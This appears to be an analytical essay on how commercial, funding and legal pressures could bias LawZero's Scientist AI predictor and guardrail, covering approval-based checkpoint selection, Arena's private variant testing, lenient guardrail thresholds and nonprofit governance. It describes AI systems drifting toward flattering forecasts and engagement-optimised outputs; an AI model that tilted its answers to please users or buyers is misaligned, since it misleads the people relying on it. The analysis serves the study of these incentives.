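Commercial pressure can affect how a forecast is worded. If a café has a 40% chance of survival, its owner could be told that it has "a solid chance" or that it is "more likely to close than to survive". Someone other than the predictor has to choose the words. If the company gave that job to a chatbot trained on approval, commercial pressure would influence the wording even if the forecast was honest. The same pressure could affect explanations. Scientist AI can list the statements behind an estimate, and an interface could put the encouraging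 ones at the top.

No training rule can determine which predictor an organization builds next. LawZero announces on its website a commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany, and support from the chipmaker NVIDIA (LawZero). Without changing any forecasts, funders could favor a tool for drug discovery over one that checks companies' public claims. Choosing what to work on is a normal part of funding research, but it can result in no good predictor for awkward questions.

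### User reactions as evidence

Bengio and colleagues allow user reactions in the data. Developers may add the observed effects of a deployed answer to a larger dataset for a later training run. The new dataset might record that a café owner rejected her 40% forecast on a certain date. The system would then have to explain the rejection, as it explains any other record.

She may know something about her café, or she may just have been disappointed. If owners reject such forecasts equally often whether or not their cafés survive, a rejection contains no information and the estimate should stay at 40%. But suppose 80% of the owners whose cafés survive reject it, compared with 60% of those whose cafés fail. A rejection then multiplies the odds of survival by 80/60, and the estimate rises to 47%. This update is legitimate because the owners' reactions help predict whether their cafés survive.

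If the predictor were instead rewarded for approval, training would raise its forecasts whenever higher numbers got fewer rejections, even if the rejections revealed nothing about cafés. Training would keep raising them for as long as that pattern held. By contrast, once a system that treats reactions as evidence has learned that owners dislike bad news, another thousand complaints of the same kind should barely change its forecasts.

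Recording reactions creates another risk. A predictor that has learned from them could predict, accurately and honestly, whether a customer will renew if she is shown 70%. The release code could request the same prediction for 40%, 50% and 60%, and show her whichever number was most likely to keep her paying. The whole system would then be optimizing for engagement, even though the predictor was never trained to please anyone. Only the rules on release criteria address this risk, so their vague wording matters.

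### How selection adds up

The ban on choosing popular checkpoints might be needed even if all the candidates are equally accurate, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a predictor and finds no difference in accuracy when it tests them. The versions vary slightly in their agreeable tilt, the number of percentage points they add to welcome forecasts. The average tilt is zero and the standard deviation is 2 points. Users' approval has a correlation of 0.5 with tilt and otherwise depends on unrelated things such as speed. The company keeps the version that users like best.

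The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected tilt is therefore

0.5 × 2 × 1.54 ≈ 1.5 percentage points.

The café's 40% becomes 41.5%, which hardly matters. But suppose the company then makes ten variations on the winner, picks the best-liked again, and continues for five rounds. Without any training on approval, the expected tilt grows to about 7.7 points, and the café's forecast rises to nearly 48%.

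This calculation assumes that the versions vary independently and follow a normal distribution, and that expected tilt rises linearly with approval. It also assumes that each round has the same spread and correlation, that new versions center on the last winner, and that nothing pulls the tilt back. If every round started again from the original model, the expected tilt would stay at 1.5 points. Testing more versions at once adds little, since even 27 would give only about 2.0 points in one round. The weakest assumption is the correlation, which nobody has measured for a predictor's numbers. With a correlation of 0.1, five rounds would add only 1.5 points.

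Accuracy tests could easily miss the early steps. A tilt of 2 points adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score, so versions that differ this much can look equally good. For forecasts near 40%, the company would need about 4,000 known outcomes before a 1.5-point bias reached two standard errors, but only about 160 for a 7.7-point bias. The company should therefore compare each new version with actual outcomes, or at least with the original model. If it compares each version only with the previous winner, it may never see the cumulative drift.

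### Choosing models by popular vote

AI companies already select models by preference on a large scale. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its public ranking has become an important advertisement for new models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models, and found that Arena let companies test several unreleased variants privately and publish a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants on the main site shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, plus 16 on Arena's ranking for models that interpret images. Google tested ten on the main site between January and March.

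Several members of the team worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes with the firms they criticized. They ran a small experiment with Cohere's models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. A company that published only the higher score would gain in both cases, although the margins of error overlapped.

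Part of the gain from choosing the best of many scores is luck, as with the identical copies, and the rest reflects qualities that voters prefer. Singh and colleagues concentrated on how selection inflates scores, but their estimates of the size of this inflation are inconsistent. Their summary of a simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20.

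Arena replied that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary. It estimated that testing 50 variants would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, enough to win roughly 52% of contests against an otherwise equal model, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in. Arena also denied favoring large companies and said that its policy had been public since March 2024. It said that private testing helps companies find their best models, "and that is a good thing".

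Arena argues persuasively that fresh votes correct a lucky score, and 11 points is a more believable estimate than 100. But fresh votes don't change the part of the score that reflects voters' real preferences. If people prefer a variant because it flatters them, more votes will confirm its lead. Whether private testing finds the "best" model therefore depends on whether voters reward the right things, and a predictor needs to be right even when voters would prefer a wrong answer.

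*The Leaderboard Illusion* does not show that the winning variants from Meta or anyone else were more sycophantic, because Singh and colleagues did not have the private scores or measure sycophancy. They did test the effect of training on Arena data. When they raised its share of a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and only 500 prompts, so the result may not carry over to the live site. The result still suggests that a model can become much better at one kind of contest without becoming much better in general.

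Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score and cap the number of variants, perhaps at three per company. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, still lets companies test multiple variants privately and withdraw them. If a model was tested before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which fixes the problem of models scoring well by luck. But a company following Bengio and colleagues' rules could not use the results to choose a predictor, however many votes Arena collected.

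### Selling a guardrail to AI companies

LawZero's first product may be a guardrail for other companies' models. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026), Iulian Serban, LawZero's research and development director, describes Scientist AI as ideal for monitoring other AI systems and blocking harmful actions. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that the immediate goal is a tool that attaches to existing models. Catherine Saine, a vice-president at LawZero, imagines working with companies such as Cohere to build LawZero's methods into their products. She says the organization still sees several possible routes to market.

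The customers would then be AI companies, and their interests matter because a guardrail can miss something dangerous or raise a false alarm and block something harmless. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are dangerous. A guardrail that wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless requests would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day, at least 99 for every dangerous request it caught. Each false alarm annoys a paying customer. The harm from a miss is much rarer and may fall mostly on people who have never used the product.

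Even an unbiased probability can therefore lead to a lenient decision. If a false alarm causes a loss F and a miss causes a loss M, blocking is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds F/(F + M). If society loses 99 times as much from a miss as from a false alarm, the guardrail should block anything with more than a 1% chance of harm. But if the company bears the full loss from a false alarm and only a tenth of the loss from a miss, its own best threshold is about 9%. The company could then accept that a request has a 5% chance of causing harm and still allow it, even though blocking it would be better for society.

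Bengio and colleagues treat the acceptable level of risk as a value judgement for the designer to make, and they call the guardrail's thresholds "user-specified". If the user is an AI company, consequence-invariant training doesn't stop the company from choosing a threshold of 9%. If the criteria were audited, that choice would at least be on record.

Buyers can also influence the seller. A company might try guardrails from several suppliers and buy the one that interrupts its customers least, much as bond issuers who pay for their own ratings can look for a more lenient agency. A supplier that loses these trials can raise its default threshold, which the paper allows, or keep the version of its predictor that gives lower estimates of harm, which the paper forbids. The buyer might not notice the difference, since both changes reduce interruptions. The lower estimates would do more damage,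 because they would mislead even a buyer who wanted to be careful.

Some buyers will want a strict product. A bank that uses someone else's chatbot, for example, may fear one disastrous answer more than a thousand unnecessary refusals. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI, so a company with a strict guardrail might find it easier to get insurance. Laws that make AI companies pay for the harm they cause would raise the companies' share of M and bring their preferred threshold closer to society's.

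Sam Ramadori, LawZero's co-president, told Patriquin that his staff would open champagne if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. LawZero would find it harder to celebrate losing a sale to a more lenient guardrail, especially since it hopes to grow from about 40 employees to 100 within a year.

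## What do nonprofit status, charters and benefit-company law actually bind?

If a shareholder-owned company lost a sale to a competitor with a more lenient guardrail, its investors would ask why it had not loosened its own, but a nonprofit has no investors. It may charge for its work, earn a surplus and pay good salaries, but it may not distribute the surplus to owners or members. Economists have debated for more than forty years whether this prohibition makes a seller more trustworthy. Lawyers also ask who can sue if the seller proves untrustworthy.

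### Why a buyer might trust a nonprofit

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the standard explanation for nonprofits in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Some buyers can't tell, even afterward, whether they got what they paid for. Someone who pays a relief agency to feed a stranger abroad, for example, never sees the meal. A profit-seeking seller could skimp and keep the difference, and buyers who expect this will stay away. Hansmann called this problem contract failure. In a nonprofit, nobody may pocket the difference, so the people in charge have less reason to skimp. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) adds that buyers may also prefer nonprofit colleges. The café owner is in a similar position, since she can't check her 40% forecast.

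Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer modeled this idea in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001). In a simplified version, a seller can save $100,000 by cutting quality without customers noticing. The owner of a for-profit firm keeps all of it. The head of a nonprofit can benefit only indirectly, perhaps through a nicer office, which is worth $40,000 to her. If cheating customers bothers each of them as much as losing $60,000 would, the owner cheats and the head of the nonprofit doesn't.

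Nonprofit status changes the decision only when b < s < b/d, where s is the saving from cheating, b is the distaste for cheating, and d is the value of a dollar taken as perks. In this example, that means savings between $60,000 and $150,000. Below that range neither the nonprofit nor the for-profit cheats, and above it both do. If the person in charge doesn't mind cheating, b is zero and the range disappears.

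*Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) argues that this last case is the normal one. Cutting quality saves work as well as money, so a nonprofit manager who wants income or leisure also has a reason to do it. Untrustworthy providers can also easily adopt the nonprofit form, so buyers can't treat it as a sign of quality. The argument is convincing for managers who care only about money and free time, but less so for researchers who join a nonprofit because they care about its purpose.

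Flattery poses a different problem for Hansmann's theory, because his buyer wants quality and fears not getting it, whereas a café owner who hopes to hear 80% is satisfied when she hears it. The ban on distributing profits weakens a seller's motive to shortchange her but leaves other motives for pleasing her, such as prestige or usage figures to show donors. The theory fits even less well when the buyer is an AI company that wants a lenient guardrail, because many of the people who need protection are not the buyers.

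Ira Ellman's *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (1982) separates nonprofits that serve donors from those that serve customers, and accepts contract failure as part of the explanation only for those that serve donors. On this view, LawZero's nonprofit status mainly assures the people and governments funding it that their money will go toward the predictor they were promised, and gives future customers much less assurance.

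### Paying for what managers can count

Nonprofit status also doesn't determine what an organization rewards its staff for. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered an employee with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Because time spent on one task leaves less for another, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one, as when teachers who are paid for test scores neglect what the tests leave out. A flat salary can work better than a bonus, even one based on an accurate measure.

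A company that sells forecasts can count return visits by the next morning, but truthfulness takes much longer to measure because a small bias may show up only after thousands of known outcomes. Suppose an engineer expects a $50 bonus for each hour she spends on retention and would give up at most $30 to spend that hour on calibration instead. She will work on retention, even though she cares about calibration.

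The effect weakens when doing one task well helps the other, as it may in a coding assistant whose users leave if the code fails. It also weakens if the employer can measure and reward the neglected task, for example by scoring forecasts once the outcomes are known. The employer can also give the tasks to different people, which is the economic case for separating a research group from a product group. Any kind of organization can use these remedies. A for-profit company can pay its forecasters a flat salary, and nonprofit status doesn't prevent an organization from paying staff bonuses based on the number of weekly users.

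### What a charity's directors owe, and to whom

In the United States, the directors of a charity must act with reasonable care, put its interests before their own, and use its assets for its stated purpose. If the charity closes or sells its business, the value has to stay in charitable use, so insiders can't turn it into an ordinary company and keep the proceeds.

State attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcing a nonprofit's purpose. Other directors can sometimes sue, but donors usually can't unless they reserved that right when they gave, and customers almost never can. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) warns that attorneys general may lack the will, the means or the political influence to supervise an AI company's nonprofit parent. OpenAI's restructuring was an exception, because California and Delaware negotiated conditions on it.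 Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI is the best-known attempt by a donor to enforce a nonprofit's purpose.

Even an energetic attorney general would struggle to police forecasts. A court can tell whether directors sold a predictor to their friends for less than it was worth, but it is poorly placed to decide whether they should have kept the checkpoint that put the café at 40% or the one that put it at 48%.

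Canadian law lets a somewhat wider group of people go to court. Under the Canada Not-for-profit Corporations Act, which covers federally incorporated nonprofits, directors must act honestly and with reasonable care in the corporation's best interests. Members, directors, officers and the federal regulator can ask a court to intervene, as can anyone the judge considers a "proper person". A user of a predictor could try to qualify as one but might not succeed. If the corporation takes more than $10,000 a year from public donors or governments, it generally needs at least three directors, two of whom are neither its officers nor its employees.

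Tax rules may matter more for LawZero, because it hopes to sell a guardrail. A US charity can sell products that advance its purpose, and can run an unrelated business on the side if it pays tax on the profits. A registered charity in Canada may generally run only a business that is linked and subordinate to its charitable purpose. Canada also has tax-exempt nonprofits that are not registered charities. The Canada Revenue Agency holds that these may not aim to make a profit, even to fund their mission, though incidental profits are acceptable. A Canadian nonprofit with large sales to AI companies would therefore probably move them into a taxable subsidiary. The subsidiary would have sales targets like any other company, and the parent's nonprofit status would help only if the parent was willing to overrule the subsidiary.

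### The duty to balance

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations in Delaware, where directors of such companies must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The statute doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Fried and Reiter point out that directors could count the three equally or give profit only 20%, but the general statute would also allow them to give profit 90%.

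A balancing decision satisfies the law if the directors were informed, had no personal stake, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". In a private company, only shareholders who together own at least 2% can sue over it. At Anthropic's valuation in February 2026, 2% was worth $7.6 billion. Directors without a conflict of interest rarely have to pay damages even if they lose, and members of the public can't sue on behalf of the public benefit. According to Gad Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), there is no reported Delaware case of shareholders trying to enforce a company's social mission in this way.

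The benefit-company form therefore protects directors whether they ship a popular but flattering model or refuse to. Weiss doubts that it adds much protection even for those who refuse. Directors of an ordinary corporation can already argue that unsafe products are bad for business in the long run, and courts seldom second-guess them. Canadian directors need the protection even less, since the Supreme Court of Canada held in 2008 that they owe their duty to the corporation rather than to its shareholders. Shareholders can also vote to give up benefit status, and xAI has dropped its own.

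### Charters, trusts and special shares

"Charter" can mean two different documents. Lawyers often use it for the certificate of incorporation, which a company files with the state and which binds its directors. AI companies also publish charters that state their principles. These have little legal force on their own, because no one outside the company has a right to enforce them, but they gain force when a binding document refers to them. OpenAI, for example, told early investors in its for-profit arm that its mission and the principles in its charter came before any obligation to make a profit. Investors who accepted those terms would find it hard to sue over lost profits, but the terms gave ChatGPT's users no right to sue if the company put profits first. A company that lies about its principles may still face claims for fraud or deceptive advertising.

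A purpose trust holds property for a goal instead of for named people. Since it has no beneficiaries to enforce it, its founding document has to name who may do so. Delaware allows such trusts for noncharitable goals, and Quebec's Civil Code has a "social trust" for purposes of general interest, including scientific ones. The family that owned the clothing company Patagonia gave all the voting shares to a purpose trust and the rest to a nonprofit, so the company has no outside investors.

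Special voting shares can let their holder elect most of the directors, or veto certain decisions, without receiving any dividends. Anthropic's trust holds such shares, but a large enough majority of the company's investors can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Since 2024, Delaware has also expressly allowed a corporation to agree in a contract with a shareholder not to take listed actions without someone's approval. Weiss concludes that an ordinary corporation can get most of the protection people seek from unusual legal forms by writing veto rights into its documents. The person with the veto can then refuse without waiting for a public official to sue.

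A controlling trust can also have the same interest in profit as investors do. The Hershey Trust has about 80% of the votes in the chocolate company, but it relies on the company's profits to run a school. Fried and Reiter note that its trustees would breach their duty if they let the company put other goals ahead of profit. Similarly, a foundation that relied on dividends from a chatbot company would have its own incentive to increase engagement, however independent its trustees were.

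### Who can the company not do without?

Weiss uses the term "aligned structuring" for arrangements meant to make a startup put the public interest before profit. They give control to people with no financial stake, limit investors' returns, or use an unusual legal form. His main objection is that formal control is only part of control. Venture capitalists pay in installments and can withhold the next one. Cloud companies can withhold computing power, and a famous founder can threaten to leave and take the staff along.

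He illustrates this with a startup whose controllers care only about society's welfare. A safety feature would raise the social value of its first product by 10 units but lower its profits. The startup's only investor threatens to cut off funding unless it releases the product immediately. If the product is worth 5 to society without the feature, the controllers will release it, because bankruptcy would leave society with zero, and society loses the extra 10. If the product is worth −5 without the feature, they let the company close, and society loses the 5 that the finished product would have been worth. The threat changes the outcome unless the product would be harmful even with the feature.

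The controllers in this example are sincere and hold all the votes, but they still release the worse product. To resist every such threat, they would have to be willing to let the company fail even when its failure left society worse off. For a predictor, the missing feature might be three more months of checking its forecasts against known outcomes.

Limits on investors' returns can also give investors a financial reason to oppose safety features. Suppose two people each own half of a company worth $100 million, and one of them can receive at most $50 million. A safety feature has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million. The uncapped owner expects to gain $2.5 million from it. The capped owner would get $50 million in the good case and $45 million in the bad one, so he expects to lose $2.5 million. A cap also has little effect on an investor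 who mainly wants early access to the technology. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture funds in which only 11% put financial returns ahead of such strategic aims.

Independent controllers may also lack the knowledge to judge what the engineers tell them. This is a serious problem for a predictor, because a trustee who reads a few dozen forecasts can't detect a small bias in them. Weiss accepts that such controllers have fewer conflicts of interest than investors do, but he thinks regulators should ask which backer a company most needs in order to survive. A laboratory without shareholders would still have to answer that question about its largest donor and its chip supplier.

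### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

Fried and Reiter worry that independent guardians may do too much, and their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an 11-seat board on which it would fill only two seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors. The board had "primary responsibility" for Ben & Jerry's social mission and for protecting the integrity of its brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance, operations and anything else the agreement did not give to the board.

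The board and Unilever kept their disputes private for two decades. The board says it objected in 2008 to closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever agreed to keep it open. If that is right, the arrangement constrained Unilever at least once.

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's board decided the company should stop selling ice cream in the territories Israel has occupied since 1967. That July the company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Over the board's objections, the chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel under a different arrangement. At least six US states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion in a short time, though Unilever had also just reported disappointing results. In June 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories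 under Hebrew and Arabic names.

The Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever, settled and later sued again. In December 2025 Unilever finished moving its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified the board's chair and two other directors, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. By late January 2026 only the owner's two appointees were left, and the former directors were challenging the changes in court.

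Fried and Reiter define "Ben & Jerry's risk" as the danger that unaccountable guardians will harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they wanted. They count the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 as the only other case. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

Two cases are a small sample, and the facts also support another explanation. The Ben & Jerry's directors had a say over the brand, but Unilever controlled the staff, the budget and the website. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may have misjudged the limits of their power. With more power, they might have achieved their aim, at an even higher cost to Unilever. Trustees who could object to a predictor's release but depended on its product managers for staff and information would be in a similarly weak position.

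The case also shows that guardians can drift from their mission. Fried and Reiter argue that the board's decision went beyond the social mission Unilever had agreed to in 2000. That mission focused on matters such as sustainability and philanthropy, and the articles of incorporation called it "nonpartisan". Whether or not they are right, trustees who choose their own successors could bias a predictor toward their own causes, and a rule that excludes only people with a commercial stake would not stop them.

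### The case for these forms

The best argument that legal forms bind companies is that companies work hard to escape them. OpenAI tried to reduce its nonprofit's power, but Fried and Reiter report that its origins as a regulated charity made this difficult. In 2025 a group that included three Nobel laureates published letters titled *Not for Private Gain*, asking the attorneys general to block the plan. They wanted the nonprofit to keep full control, including the power to dismiss executives. They also stressed that an attorney general can supervise a nonprofit, while a public benefit corporation's duty to its mission is "toothless in practice". Weiss accepts much of this but replies that investors and founders can put pressure on whoever holds formal control.

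His reply is strongest for companies that need billions of dollars from investors, which many nonprofits don't. Hwang and Lund's *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025) mentions two nonprofits, the American Automobile Association, with more than 59 million members, and the investigative newsroom ProPublica. Fried and Reiter's warning also concerns a clash between guardians and investors, so it hardly applies where there are no investors.

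Fried and Reiter add that restraint at one or two AI companies does society little good, because rivals will take up whatever those companies abandon. This is a good argument about dangerous products but a weak one about predictors, because one predictor that gives 40% is useful to the café owner even if every other system gives 80%.

### What each form can reach

Commercial pressure could affect a predictor through at least seven decisions, from which data to use to which project to take on next. The table compares how far each legal form binds those decisions.

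| Legal form | Who can enforce it | What it can reach | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit or charity | Mainly attorneys general in the US; in Canada also members, directors and others a court accepts | Owners' demands for profit; spending outside the stated purpose | Pressure from donors and customers; staff bonuses |
| Published charter alone | Usually nobody | Nothing directly | All seven decisions |
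| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders with at least 2% of a private company | Directors' freedom to reject a popular checkpoint or a lenient threshold | All seven decisions, if directors prefer profit |
| Purpose trust with voting shares | Trustees by voting; an enforcer named in the trust | The choice of directors, and through them budgets and release rules | Daily choices about data, test questions and wording |
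| Contractual veto | The person who holds it | Any decision the contract names | Any decision it omits |

Of the forms discussed here, only the contractual veto can directly block a technical decision. For example, a contract could require the trustees' approval for any change to the guardrail's threshold and for any release in which customer ratings influenced the choice of checkpoint. Delaware courts have not settled how far such contracts can go. The trustees would also need to learn about a release in time to stop it. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full control of the company in November 2022, but its outside directors found out about ChatGPT only after the launch.

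## How is LawZero insulated, and from whom?

LawZero has no chatbot or other mass-market product, so its researchers have no daily users to keep and no subscriptions to renew. This removes the usual engagement incentive more thoroughly than any bylaw could. But LawZero still depends on funders and computer suppliers, and will eventually need customers. Any of them may have preferences about a predictor's outputs.

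### Why Bengio chose a nonprofit

At its launch, LawZero offered its researchers "an environment dedicated to prioritizing safety over commercial imperatives". Bengio's complaint about commercial laboratories is largely that competition narrows their attention. He told Wiblin that the leading companies could afford to try a different way of training AI, but they put all their effort into small changes to the current recipe because they are so busy keeping up with each other. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, recalls Bengio's remark at Davos a year earlier that AI agents are where companies "can make the fast buck". LawZero also wants AI to be a global public good, which shareholders expecting exclusive rights would probably resist.

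Bengio also has a psychological reason. He told Goldman that competition leads companies to see their own work as inherently beneficial, and that people then shut out thoughts that threaten this self-image. He told Wiblin that he himself had known the arguments about losing control of AI for more than a decade without taking them very seriously, because he was working on making AI smarter and wanted to feel good about his work. "It's not money," he said. If he is right, being a nonprofit only partly solves the problem. LawZero's researchers have staked a great deal on Scientist AI, and they might be slow to believe a bad test result even though nobody would profit from a good one.

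### The board and its two jobs

LawZero incorporated as a Canadian nonprofit in May 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Mila, a Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, incubated LawZero and became its "operating partner". When Patriquin visited in 2026, LawZero's staff were working on the second floor of Mila's headquarters.

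LawZero (2026) named six directors in January 2026. The chair is Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation. The others are Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the former Rolls-Royce chief executive Sir John Rose, Mila's chief executive Valérie Pisano, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. LawZero's Global Advisory Council began with Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, and Jacinda Ardern, a former prime minister of New Zealand, joined in March.

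None of the directors' biographies mentions a current job at a company that sells AI models, or in the Canadian or German government, which is a good start. But Bengio sits on the board that oversees his own work as co-president, and Pisano runs the institute that helps to operate LawZero, so she would have a conflict of interest in any dispute between the institute and LawZero.

The board's duties are a bigger problem than its membership. The directors are supposed to keep LawZero true to its mission, but their priorities for the first year also included fundraising and a strategy for getting computing power. They might therefore have to refuse requests from funders whose money they helped win. Most nonprofit boards have this problem, and it gets worse when a few funders provide most of the money.

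Bengio told Goldman that the board is there for "difficult decisions" that are not just technical, such as whom to work with, how to share the work and how to keep it from becoming a tool of domination. A firewall needs someone to make these decisions, but LawZero's announcements of its launch and its board don't include the rules for making them. They contain no bylaws, conflict-of-interest rules or licensing policy. They also don't list the corporation's members, who in a Canadian nonprofit normally elect the directors, so readers can't tell who could replace the board. There is no mention of charitable registration, or of any bar on setting up a for-profit company to sell the guardrail. Some of this information may be on file elsewhere, since a federally incorporated nonprofit has to send its bylaws to the regulator and the Canada Revenue Agency keeps a public list of charities.

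LawZero's *Team* page lists the heads of METR and Transluce, two organizations that test other developers' models, and the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. They would be well qualified to examine a predictor, but their ties to LawZero would make them less independent.

### Where the money comes from

LawZero started with donations from funders including the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology), Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and Open Philanthropy (a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving). The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* puts the total at US$30 million at launch in June 2025 and more than US$35 million that August, when the Gates Foundation added a grant of undisclosed size. LawZero (2025) said the grant was for safety benchmarks and algorithms. Wiblin still gave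 the total as about $35 million in April 2026, so either donations had slowed sharply or the figure was out of date.

By then LawZero was already talking to governments. In February 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). In September LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. Some headlines left out "up to", but LawZero may never receive the full amount.

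Germany's share is half, about €100 million, according to the AFP story *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben* in Unternehmen-Heute. The German digital ministry said its money would support research and development at LawZero's new Berlin office. No other conditions or payment schedule have emerged so far.

The payment schedule would show how much power the governments have. A government that paid its C$150 million in advance could do little about an unwelcome forecast beyond objecting to it. If it paid C$30 million a year for five years, it could threaten to stop, much like the venture capitalists Weiss described.

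In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, but did not give the amount or terms. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), an article in the technology publication BetaKit, reports that the public money will help LawZero set up dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada with two Canadian data-center companies, Hypertec and 5C. Neither the price nor the ownership of the machines is publicly known.

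At 70 US cents to the Canadian dollar, C$300 million would be worth US$210 million, six times what LawZero had raised from donors. If the governments paid in full and nobody else gave anything more, they would provide about 86% of the total. The table lists the main backers, with an invented example of a forecast each might welcome.

| Backer | Contribution | Known terms | A forecast it might welcome |
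|---|---|---|---|
| Donors worried about AI risk | Part of the first US$35 million | None announced | Advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe without better safeguards |
| Gates Foundation | A grant of undisclosed size | For safety benchmarks and algorithms | A vaccine program it funds will meet its target |
| NVIDIA | Computing resources | None announced | Demand for AI chips will keep growing |
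| Canada | Up to C$150 million | None announced | The national AI strategy will create the promised jobs |
| Germany | Up to C$150 million | For research at the German site | German companies will catch up in AI |
| Hypertec and 5C | Data centers | None announced | New data centers will not raise household electricity bills |

### What the funders might like to hear

Nobody has reported that any of these backers asked LawZero for a particular answer, and they could hardly have done so yet, because Scientist AI is still in development. Their public statements give some idea of what they hope for.

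Canada and Germany have commercial and national aims for AI as well as safety aims. When their ministers agreed to work together on AI in December 2025, they stressed the importance of "commercial champions" that could compete globally, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025). Two months later the German minister, Karsten Wildberger, spoke of "expanding opportunities for our companies". Solomon, the Canadian minister, said in September that investing in LawZero would help ensure that the next generation of AI is built "on Canadian terms".

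These aims could conflict with an honest guardrail. Patriquin notes that Solomon has mentioned LawZero together with Cohere, a Toronto company that sells AI models and might one day use LawZero's methods. Suppose the guardrail estimated that Cohere's models were twice as likely as an American rival's to give dangerous advice. The estimate would help Cohere's customers but embarrass a minister who had promoted both organizations. Governments also have a stake in forecasts about themselves, such as whether unemployment will fall before the next election.

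Private donors could push the predictor toward pessimism about AI rather than flattery. Several of them support LawZero because they think AI might cause a catastrophe, and a predictor that put the risk at 0.1% would weaken the case for funding LawZero. Many of LawZero's staff probably joined for the same reason. If staff chose the data or the starting probabilities with this in mind, the predictor could overestimate the risk even without commercial pressure.

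LawZero now describes its independence more narrowly than it did at launch, when it claimed insulation from "market and government pressures". By December 2026, LawZero thanked "government partners" on its homepage and mentioned insulation only from market pressures. The narrower wording had already appeared in June, in a copy of LawZero's self-description in the Civic Tech Field Guide's *LawZero* entry, so the C$300 million can't have prompted the change. Ottawa's letter of intent came four months before that copy, but there is no evidence that it was the reason. The new wording is easier to defend, since an organization that may get most of its money from two governments can't be fully insulated from them.

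### The case for public money

LawZero needs the money for computers. Donors had given enough to pay a small research team, and Ramadori told Patriquin that he wanted federal support partly to pay for growth and computing power. LawZero also argues that the Canadian infrastructure will keep its research and expertise in the country, a benefit the government can cite.

If a predictor is going to be very powerful, Bengio also has a good political reason to want elected governments involved from the beginning. He told Wiblin that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is more likely than people accidentally losing control of AI, partly because he sees a technical path to preventing such accidents. He wants control of powerful AI to be spread out, so that no one or two companies or governments hold it. He would start with a group of democracies that agree to develop advanced AI safely,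 not to use it to dominate other countries, and to share the benefits.

Support from two governments could also protect LawZero, since neither can easily steer the predictor if they want different things. But Canada and Germany want some of the same things, including successful domestic AI companies. Each can also apply pressure on its own. If Germany stopped paying, the Berlin office would be in trouble even if Canada was happy.

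Bengio warned Goldman that a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons". The ministers who agreed to fund LawZero will eventually leave office, and their successors may be less tolerant of unwelcome forecasts. Bengio's main safeguard is the board, which is meant to keep LawZero committed to democratic values and human rights.

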